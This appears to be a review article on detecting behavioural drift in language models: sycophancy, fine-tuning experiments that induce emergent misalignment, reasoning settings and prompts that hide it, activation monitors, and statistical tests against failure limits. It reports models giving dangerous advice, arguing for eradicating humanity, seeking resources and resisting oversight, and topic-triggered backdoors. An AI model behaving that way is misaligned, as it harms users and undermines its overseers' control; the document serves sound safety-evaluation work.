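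None of these studies proposes an acceptable level of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pre-release audits using metrics like theirs, but they don't name a failing score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives a reason not to set the level at zero, warning that training against sycophancy can make a model worse at changing its mind when it should. A limit on how often a model gives way would penalise it for accepting a valid correction. One of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used avoids this by separately counting the cases where a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one, and a limit could apply only to those.

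### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, many users saw the reduction in warmth as the harmful change. They called the new models "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The #keep4o protests flared up again when the company announced it would end access to GPT-4o through its API in February 2026.

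Attachment was only part of the complaint. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o's habits, or objected to losing the choice of model: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which used a later and much larger collection, classed about 10% of posts as mainly about users' rights and AI governance. People who post under a protest hashtag are not a representative sample of users, so these figures describe the movement and not ChatGPT users as a whole.

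OpenAI was starting to treat this kind of attachment as a failure. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that in October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests, so a reply that a #keep4o supporter valued as companionship could now count against the model. OpenAI also released an update that month meant to handle distressed users better. That update may well explain the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues measured in ChatGPT-5 the same month.

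Both sides might accept a model that stayed warm without endorsing bad decisions. Cheng and colleagues tested the two qualities separately by giving people replies that varied in both tone and agreement. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that warmth alone does little harm. But agreement made people significantly more likely to return and a warm tone didn't, so warmth alone may not satisfy those who miss GPT-4o. The participants read only one reply about an imagined dispute, so these results may not apply to people who talk with a model daily for months.

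In October 2025, Altman responded by letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". Each personality can drift separately, so a sycophancy test on only the default would miss a "friendly" personality that had begun to agree with everything.

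## Measuring drift of known size: a 2026 fine-tuning experiment

When ChatGPT's behaviour changed in 2023 and 2025, outsiders had no independent record of how much it had changed, so they could not check whether their tests measured the change correctly. Kaplan avoided this problem in October 2026 by causing drift on purpose. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful, and tested how much harmful advice it took to make their behaviour on other subjects measurably worse.

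### Why narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Kaplan relied on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on many others. The first known case was Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o. The model's answers included telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Under a 10% limit, the model would have failed on the eight questions but passed on the 48.

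When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code's apparent purpose evidently mattered. One theory is that such training strengthens a malicious character the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this theory, reporting that blocking one pattern of internal activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Kaplan instead favours the theory that the new training wears away the model's earlier safety training.

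Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank until it was trained on 1,600 general instructions. It still refused when given the same amount of training on school maths problems instead.

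Training runs with the same model and data but different random seeds also differed, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A company that approves a fine-tuned model and later retrains it on the same data should therefore test the new copy.

### Creating drift in known doses

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied, from 0% to 100%. Sets with a larger share kept all the harmful answers from the sets with smaller shares. The reference version was the model trained only on correct advice, because a comparison with the original model would have mixed the effect of harmful advice with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Training Llama on correct advice alone cut its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

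A customer who approved the original Llama would care about those 19 points whatever caused them, so a tolerance should limit drift from the approved version. The comparison with a harmlessly trained model can then help find the cause.

The tests covered three behaviours. Thirty questions tested self-interest, Kaplan's term for whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task did not need. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. The last 35 were harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each question in the first two sets and classified the replies. On self-interest, only a clear refusal of the extra resource counted as aligned.

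Kaplan paired each answer from a fine-tuned model with the reference version's answer to the same wording. A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so most of the effect of its difficulty cancels out. Answers to six paraphrases of a question are still not independent, because a model that asks for more computing power in one wording will probably do so in the next. In one comparison, this correlation tripled the variance, so 180 answers carried about as much information as 60 independent ones.

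### What the test reads when nothing has changed

Every version answered every question twice, so Kaplan could run a null test by comparing two sets of answers from the same version. A biased classifier doesn't invalidate this test, because the bias affects both sets equally. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

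Most of that noise came from the models. When Kaplan had the same 600 replies classified again, 98.5% got the same label, and the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Even at 16%, a perfectly consistent classifier would shrink the standard error by only 8%, while doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%.

Kaplan argues that a consistent classifier's errors cancel when it scores the versions before and after a change. This is true of errors that add the same amount to both rates, but missed cases make the change look smaller. The classifier for medical advice caught 77% of the answers known to be harmful, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7. A company would need to correct for the classifier's errors before comparing such a rate with an absolute limit.

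Differences between servers can add noise that you can't detect by running a null test on one machine. The unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, though the largest gap almost disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position. The appliance shop that lost its January model but kept the stored answers would have this problem, because it couldn't rerun the old model on the new server.

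Software faults can also look like drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) introduced the method a month earlier to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. That study included a speed-up technique that is mathematically proven to leave the distribution of answers unchanged, so any difference had to come from the software. During development, this check exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality.

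### How small a change the test can detect

Kaplan puts the minimum detectable drift at 2.8 standard errors, because a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size. A measured change is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But measurements scatter around the true value, so a true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant only about half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.8, raises that chance to 80%.

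The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Halving the detectable change therefore takes four times as many questions, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. Kaplan's results give an idea of what it would cost to detect a drift of 1 point, the margin in the appliance shop's tolerance:

| Test | Questions used | Minimum detectable drift, in points | Questions needed to detect 1 point |
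|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | 30 | 3.2 | about 300 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off | 30 | 8.0 | about 1,900 |
| Self-interest, Llama | 30 | 10.8 | about 3,500 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen with reasoning on | 35 | 14.7 | about 7,600 |

The last column assumes that new questions would be as variable as the old ones. The first row needs few questions because Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little. Someone who worries more about missing drift than about extra testing can aim for a 95% chance of detection, which takes about two-thirds more questions.

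A company can't enforce a drift limit smaller than its test can detect. When Kaplan trained Qwen on correct advice only, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87% to 79% with reasoning on. That drop exceeds a 5-point limit, but with only 35 questions it was within the noise. A company with that limit could add questions or accept a wider margin. If it keeps the 5-point limit and the 35 questions, a non-inferiority test will reject most harmless updates.

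Very low failure rates need even more data. For two independent sets of replies, the number required from each model is roughly

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

With rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, this gives about 4,000 independent replies per model. If overlap between paraphrases tripled the variance, it would take 12,000. Even with thousands of replies to the same eight questions, the result would still depend on those questions. Kaplan cites work by Dickson in which nine open models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without that training. Such small rates can be informative when researchers pool many models, but seldom for one update to one model.

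The scoring rule can matter as much as the sample size. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same replies with different judge models and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences and classed 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Anyone who sets a 5% limit must therefore also specify the judge and cut-off, and may still flag models whose training data was unusual but harmless.

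When a test finds no drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice was 1.2 points worse on self-interest. The interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 0.9 better, so the bound is 2.9 points. With reasoning off, Qwen trained on 25% harmful advice was 4.7 points worse. The interval ran from 9.2 points worse to 0.3 better, so the bound is 9.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the second result is consistent with a drift about three times as large.

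### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Kaplan tested the fine-tuned versions with reasoning on and off. In the table, drift is the change in aligned rate compared with the version trained on correct advice, tested in the same reasoning setting. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to medical questions that were not in its training data.

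| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

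When harmful data made up 75% of its training data, Qwen was 30 points worse with reasoning off, but the drift was too small to detect with reasoning on. A tester who kept reasoning on would miss this and conclude that Qwen resists harmful training until it makes up nearly all the data. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, was 19 points worse at 75% and 31 points worse at 100%.

The 1.2-point figure probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. When Qwen used all 8,000 of its allowed tokens (word fragments) without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. In another run, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% version was then 4.4 points worse, a detectable difference. Anyone setting a tolerance for a reasoning model has to specify how unfinished replies are counted.

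Switching reasoning off can push a model past a drift limit even without any training. The unmodified Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest 96% of the time with reasoning on and 83% with it off. This 13-point gap is slightly larger than the drift that wholly harmful training caused with reasoning on. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore breach a 5-point relative limit.

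### Why reasoning might conceal the drift

In the 75% harmful condition, a small amount of reasoning removed most of the drift. Drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of it, although in most of those runs Kaplan cut the reasoning off before the model had finished.

One possible cause is that the training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning. Training may therefore have mainly changed how the model answers directly, in which case any reasoning phase would move it partway back to its earlier behavior. To test this, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with filler, 256 tokens of repeated dots. Drift at 75% fell from 23 points to 15 with filler and to 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because deliberation lets the original safety training take effect. The evidence on filler is weak,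 since only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear.

Reasoning raises every version's aligned rate, which leaves less room for differences near the top of the scale. This explains part of the effect, but it can't account for most of a 30-point gap. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning a model on answers that include reasoning, to see whether the drift then appears with reasoning on.

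The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, had studied a model whose misaligned responses often paired misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer. Kaplan found this pattern in 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. In the 100% version, the more common mismatch was aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer.

Reasoning can also be the less safe setting. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four unmodified models from the older Qwen3 family on harmful requests. All four gave harmful answers more often with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 23% with reasoning and 8% without. A company can't assume it knows which setting is worse, so it has to test both.

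### Other settings that hide a fault

A system prompt can make as much difference as the reasoning setting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports on a GPT-4o model trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to write its answer in a template for Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Models trained first on insecure code alone still showed this kind of prompt-dependent misalignment after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations.

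The trigger can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when the person was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

A test result therefore covers only the configuration tested. A company can't test every topic, but it can test the reasoning settings and system prompts it sells, and repeat the test when a customer uses a different one. For a fine-tuned model, it can also use the training data to choose test questions. For example, the poisoned recipes would have been easier to catch with a few questions about the sea.

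One of Kaplan's reassuring results has the same limitation. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question, as though Qwen had given the answers itself. Any drift in self-interest was within 2.5 points, but Kaplan ran this experiment only with reasoning on, which had also concealed the effects of training. The harmful exchanges did stop Qwen from finishing its answers to 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. An aligned rate calculated only from completed answers would omit these failures.

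### Looking for drift inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, they can record the activations when they instruct the model to be honest and again when they instruct it to be dishonest. The average difference between the two sets defines a direction, and evaluators can measure how far later versions of the model have moved along it. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits.

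Kaplan used code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) that measures seven traits. When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. Self-interest drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its full size. The internal readings showed a change that the answers with reasoning on did not.

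The readings also moved after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful content then added a further shift about half as large, though the model's answers became no more self-interested after the correct advice. Two training runs with different seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits. A fixed limit on one such reading would raise many false alarms.

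Nghiem and colleagues got better results by combining the seven readings in a monitor that predicts a model's misalignment rate and flags any version with a predicted rate above 6%. On three training topics not used to build it, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

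The 6% line came from tuning the monitor on earlier training runs, not from a judgment about acceptable harm. The monitor also needs recalibration for new models. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version before recalibration and 16% afterwards. It seldom gives early warning. Of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm in four before the model's behaviour crossed the 6% line, in 16 at the same checkpoint and in four afterwards.

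An internal reading can also miss a fault if it is taken at the wrong token position. Cao and colleagues built simple classifiers from each original model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Internal readings therefore seem more useful for deciding when to run a behavioural test than as the measure on which to set a tolerance.

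### A limit for each behaviour

Before the main experiment, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven behaviours with reasoning on. The overall aligned rate of the wholly harmful version fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second figure was borderline. Kaplan picked these two behaviours for the main study because they had moved most, and wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, self-interest drifted by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up the largest of several noisy results.

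Domingues and colleagues examined the same problem on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate). They also gave each fine-tuned model the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination had worsened by 0.18.

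The single score correlated well with the overall amount of misalignment (0.84). It can help a company spot a badly damaged model quickly, but it is a poor basis for approving a model that might have become deceptive without becoming misaligned in other ways.

Setting a separate limit for each behaviour means testing with more questions. Suppose a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing the test for each of eight behaviours, and the results are independent. It would pass all eight only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about a 97% chance of passing each test, which takes nearly twice as many questions per behaviour. A company might reasonably set wide margins for minor behaviours and use most of its questions to test the dangerous ones.

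### Where the 5-point figure came from

Kaplan treated drift of less than 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments, and later reported which undetected changes could be shown to fall within that range. The paper doesn't argue that 5 points is safe, and Kaplan says it was not set as a bound before the measurements. Kaplan did set a bound before the main run of the earlier study of answer quality. It was 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, chosen partly because that was the resolution of the pilot tests. Setting a bound in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their results, but it doesn't show that the bound is small enough.

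With reasoning on, the 75% version of Qwen would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, because the 95% interval for its self-interest drift ran from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. But with reasoning off, it gave harmful answers to 42% of medical questions, so a pass could mean little. The score also counts a hedge and an attempt to gain more access as equal failures. Five more failures in every 100 answers might be tolerable if they were hedges but not if they were attempts to gain access.

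The doses don't establish a safe share of harmful training data either. Kaplan tested two small models, mostly with one training run per dose and with data chosen because it causes misalignment. Susceptibility also varies widely between models. On the scale that Domingues and colleagues used, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because their training method altered less of the second model.

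Kaplan didn't test provider updates, which could behave differently because they may change many things at once and by smaller amounts. Kaplan also didn't test models that hide drift on purpose. The questions looked so much like a test that the models' awareness of being evaluated could have affected their answers, although the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others.

It is also unclear whether reasoning would conceal as much in a larger model. In an experiment Kaplan cites, Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice and found that it gave misaligned answers with reasoning on. They used only wholly harmful or wholly correct data, so their results don't show whether that model would have looked unchanged at 75%.

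## Testing a failure rate against a limit when the judge makes mistakes

A judge's mistakes can make a safe system appear to exceed a fixed limit or an unsafe one appear to stay below it. Kaplan's classifier, for example, missed 23% of the medical answers known to be harmful. Having people score every response would avoid the problem, but it is slow and expensive. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) work out what a company can conclude when a judge model scores thousands of responses and people score only a hundred or so.

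### From flags to failures

Two error rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Together they determine how often it flags anything:

flag rate = TPR × failure rate + FPR × (1 − failure rate)

Suppose the limit is 1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%. If a system fails at exactly the limit, 10,000 of its responses contain 100 failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 acceptable responses. In total it flags 288 responses, or 2.88%, and more than two-thirds of those flags are wrong. A company that counted every flag as a failure would think the system was failing almost three times as often as the limit allows.

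The equation also works in reverse:

failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

The correction depends on knowing the two error rates, and at a 1% limit a small mistake about the FPR makes the answer wrong. With a 2% FPR, a flawless system would have a flag rate of 2%, and a system at the limit would have one of 2.88%. If the FPR is really 1%, a flag rate of 2.88% means that the system fails 2.1% of the time, about twice the limit. If it is really 3%, even a flawless system would have a higher flag rate than that. A judge with a 2% FPR could easily produce anywhere from zero to five false flags on 100 acceptable responses, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish a 1% FPR from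 a 3% one. Running the judge on another million responses wouldn't help, because that would measure the flag rate more precisely but not the judge's error rates.

### The test and what it guarantees

Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into the pass mark. The judge first scores the responses that people have already labelled, which gives estimates of its TPR and FPR. The tester uses these to convert the limit, α, into the flag rate expected at the limit, α′ (2.88% in the example). The system passes only if its flag rate is below

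α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here N is the number of responses that only the judge scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable responses that people labelled. The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the flag rate, the TPR and the FPR. Fewer human labels make the pass mark stricter.

The null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit, so the company has to show that it is below the limit. Feng and colleagues show that the chance of certifying a system that is over the limit is at most 5%, plus an error term that they don't quantify but that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is tiny, which is when a safety team would most want the guarantee.

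The simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 trials per setting. Other experiments covered toxic-comment classifiers and the safety of answers from an older model, Alpaca-7B. The rate of false certifications stayed near 5%. The test certified acceptable systems more often than a test using only the human labels when the judge was good, but less often when the judge was poor.

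A 25% limit is lenient for anything dangerous, and the benefit doesn't extend to strict limits. The table applies the formula to the judge described above, assuming 10,000 judge-scored responses and a human-labelled set whose failure rate equals the limit.

| Limit | Human labels | Highest measured failure rate that passes, human labels alone | The same, with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 17.9% | 21.3% |
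| 1% | 100 | none | none |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.48% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.84% | 0.59% |

The judge helps when the limit is 25%, but at a 1% limit the company would do better to ignore it, because false flags outnumber the real failures. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using. For a system that fails 0.5% of the time, tested against a 1% limit, a judge with a 90% true positive rate would need a false positive rate below about 0.2% to meet that condition.

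The paper's worked examples show how much the result depends on chance when the human-labelled set is small. A toxicity classifier mislabelled 41% of comments, so it should have failed a 30% limit. In one draw of 25 human-labelled comments, the judge's FPR was estimated at 53%. That raised the converted limit to 67%, and the classifier passed with a flag rate of 45%. In another draw, the FPR was estimated at zero and the classifier correctly failed. It passed the test based on human labels alone, because it had mislabelled only three of those 25 comments.

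Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts with the failure rate from human labels and adjusts it using the judge's scores. Some versions give a poor judge very little weight. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, these methods usually certified more of the acceptable systems than their own method did, though no method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues accept the lower certification rate because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps a company choose a better one. A follow-up, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), uses the human labels to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. This cut the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%, or 30% when combined with grouping responses by the judge's confidence. The larger reduction is equivalent to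 having roughly 40% more labels, which is useful but far too little to make the 1% test practical.

Having people check the flagged responses might help more. In the example, they would check 288 of the 10,000 responses and confirm 90 failures. The calculation would then no longer need the FPR, and an error in the TPR would matter much less. If the judge caught 80% of failures instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 1% to about 1.1%. The company would still need enough known failures to measure the TPR. It could plant some, as Kaplan did with the medical advice, though planted failures may be easier for a judge to detect than real ones.

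### An unchanged judge can still become less accurate

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later version of the system is risky, because the rates can change with the model being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The variance of the corrected estimate scales with one over the square of this gap, so it is about seven times as large at a gap of 0.38 as at a gap of 1. Using one model's error rates for both can also bias the comparison, and in one of Fiedler's cases the estimate ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

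For a drift test, the two models are the old and new versions of the same system. Suppose an update makes the appliance shop's assistant wordier, and the judge's FPR on its replies rises from 2% to 3%. With the old correction, the failure rate would appear to rise by 1.1 points, more than the shop's whole margin, even though the advice is as safe as before. People therefore need to label some responses from each new version.

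### What zero failures can show

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

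With no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%, which is why no system in the table could pass a 1% limit with 100 human labels. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a 1% limit requires exactly 299 trials without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that. But a limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 trials without a failure, and Kaur argues that evidence for such rare harms has to come from something other than bigger benchmarks.

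Whether zero observed errors is good enough depends on the tolerance. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method produced no false detections in 20 fault-free cases, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its false detection rate. The method passed because this was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Such a bound can't be calculated without the number of trials, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that developers count trials differently. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. This difference matters because even 300 attempts at one task without a failure provide little evidence about other tasks.

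The rule also assumes that every failure would be noticed. If the judge catches only 77% of failures, as Kaplan's did, a 1% bound requires about 390 clean trials instead of 300.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates the rate of rare failures by sampling under conditions that make them more common, then correcting for those conditions. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. But where the amplified failures overlapped little with the real ones, some estimates were far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure dominated the result.

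### Checking every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If a company runs it every week on fresh questions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The company could divide the 5% by 52 and test each week at about 0.1%, but it would then need about 2.5 times as many questions to keep the same chance of catching a given change in any one week.

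False alarms accumulate quickly when checks are automated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial model endpoints over more than four months, roughly half a million checks in all. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced tens of thousands of false alarms. The researchers instead reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This avoids large numbers of false alarms, but without a record of the true changes, they couldn't tell how many they missed.

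Weekly tests also waste information, because each one uses only that week's results. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines results across weeks. Suppose the appliance shop's assistant normally fails on 40 of 2,000 fresh questions a week. Each week the shop subtracts 43 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It investigates when the total passes 30. If an update leads to 46, 51, 44, 49, 52 and 47 failures over six weeks, the total goes 3, 11, 12, 18, 27, 31. The shop therefore investigates in the sixth week, even though no single week's count looked alarming.

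On an unchanged system, this chart and a rule that flags any single week with 60 or more failures would each give a false alarm about once in ten years. If the weekly average rises from 40 failures to 47, the chart detects the change in about eight weeks and the single-week rule in about 27. The chart is suited to slow, modest drift, but the single-week rule is just as good for a sudden jump to 80 failures.

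A chart tuned for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM settings on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The same settings detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Some newer tests stay valid no matter how often the tester checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the system is within its limit. Suppose the limit is 3% and the tester starts with £1. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.5, and each acceptable response multiplies it by about 0.985. At a failure rate of exactly 3%, these bets are fair, so the tester gains nothing on average. Ville's 1939 theorem implies that the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every response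 and raise the alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. If the failure rate is 5%, reaching £20 takes about 550 responses on average.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used such a test to compare a model's toxicity with that of an earlier version. A neural network chose the bets. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training. The test caught almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 samples and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. Users can also set how much change the test tolerates.

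The judge itself can change during monitoring, and Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses a betting test to detect this. The current judge keeps re-scoring 200 old responses that people have already labelled. Since those responses never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model and tried three detectors on two kinds of text:

| Detector | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the lenient judge |
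|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test, repeated at every new score | 75% and 67% | 73% on the first kind of text |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Betting test | 3% on the first kind of text | 97% and 83% |

The betting test needed around 500 items to detect the lenient judge. With only 50 labelled responses, re-scored less often, it did so 7% of the time. In another experiment with so few labels, Li's monitor attributed most changes in the judge to the product, which could lead a company to roll back a system that was working properly. Re-scoring old responses also can't detect the problem Fiedler found, in which an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on a new model's answers.

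In long deployments, betting tests can become slow to detect a rise in the failure rate. If the system fails 2% of the time for 1,000 responses, the tester's £1 will typically shrink to less than a tenth of a penny. Detecting a later rise to 5% would then take about 1,850 responses, compared with 550 if the rate had been 5% from the start. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

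A test based on the average since launch can be slow for a similar reason. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines human and judge labels to test whether the average failure rate since monitoring began exceeds a baseline plus a tolerance. Suppose the baseline is 2% and the tolerance is 1 point. If a system fails 2% of the time for 40 weeks and then 6% of the time, its average takes another 14 weeks to pass 3%, even with perfect measurement. Anyone using this method has to accept such delays or restart the average regularly.

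### Watching many behaviours

If a company monitors 20 behaviours with independent 5% tests, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Li's monitor tracks five qualities across six topics, which makes 30 bets, so the money in a bet has to reach 30 times the amount needed without the correction before it raises an alarm. Because the money grows by multiplication, reaching that amount takes only about 2.5 times as long at the 10% error rate Li used. Pooling the topics would remove most of the correction, but in Li's experiments a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

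Betting tests are another option. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several such bets is also a valid bet, even if the behaviours are related, so it needs no correction. The average raises an alarm whenever the Bonferroni rule would, and also when several behaviours worsen moderately together. The company then has to find out which behaviours caused the alarm.

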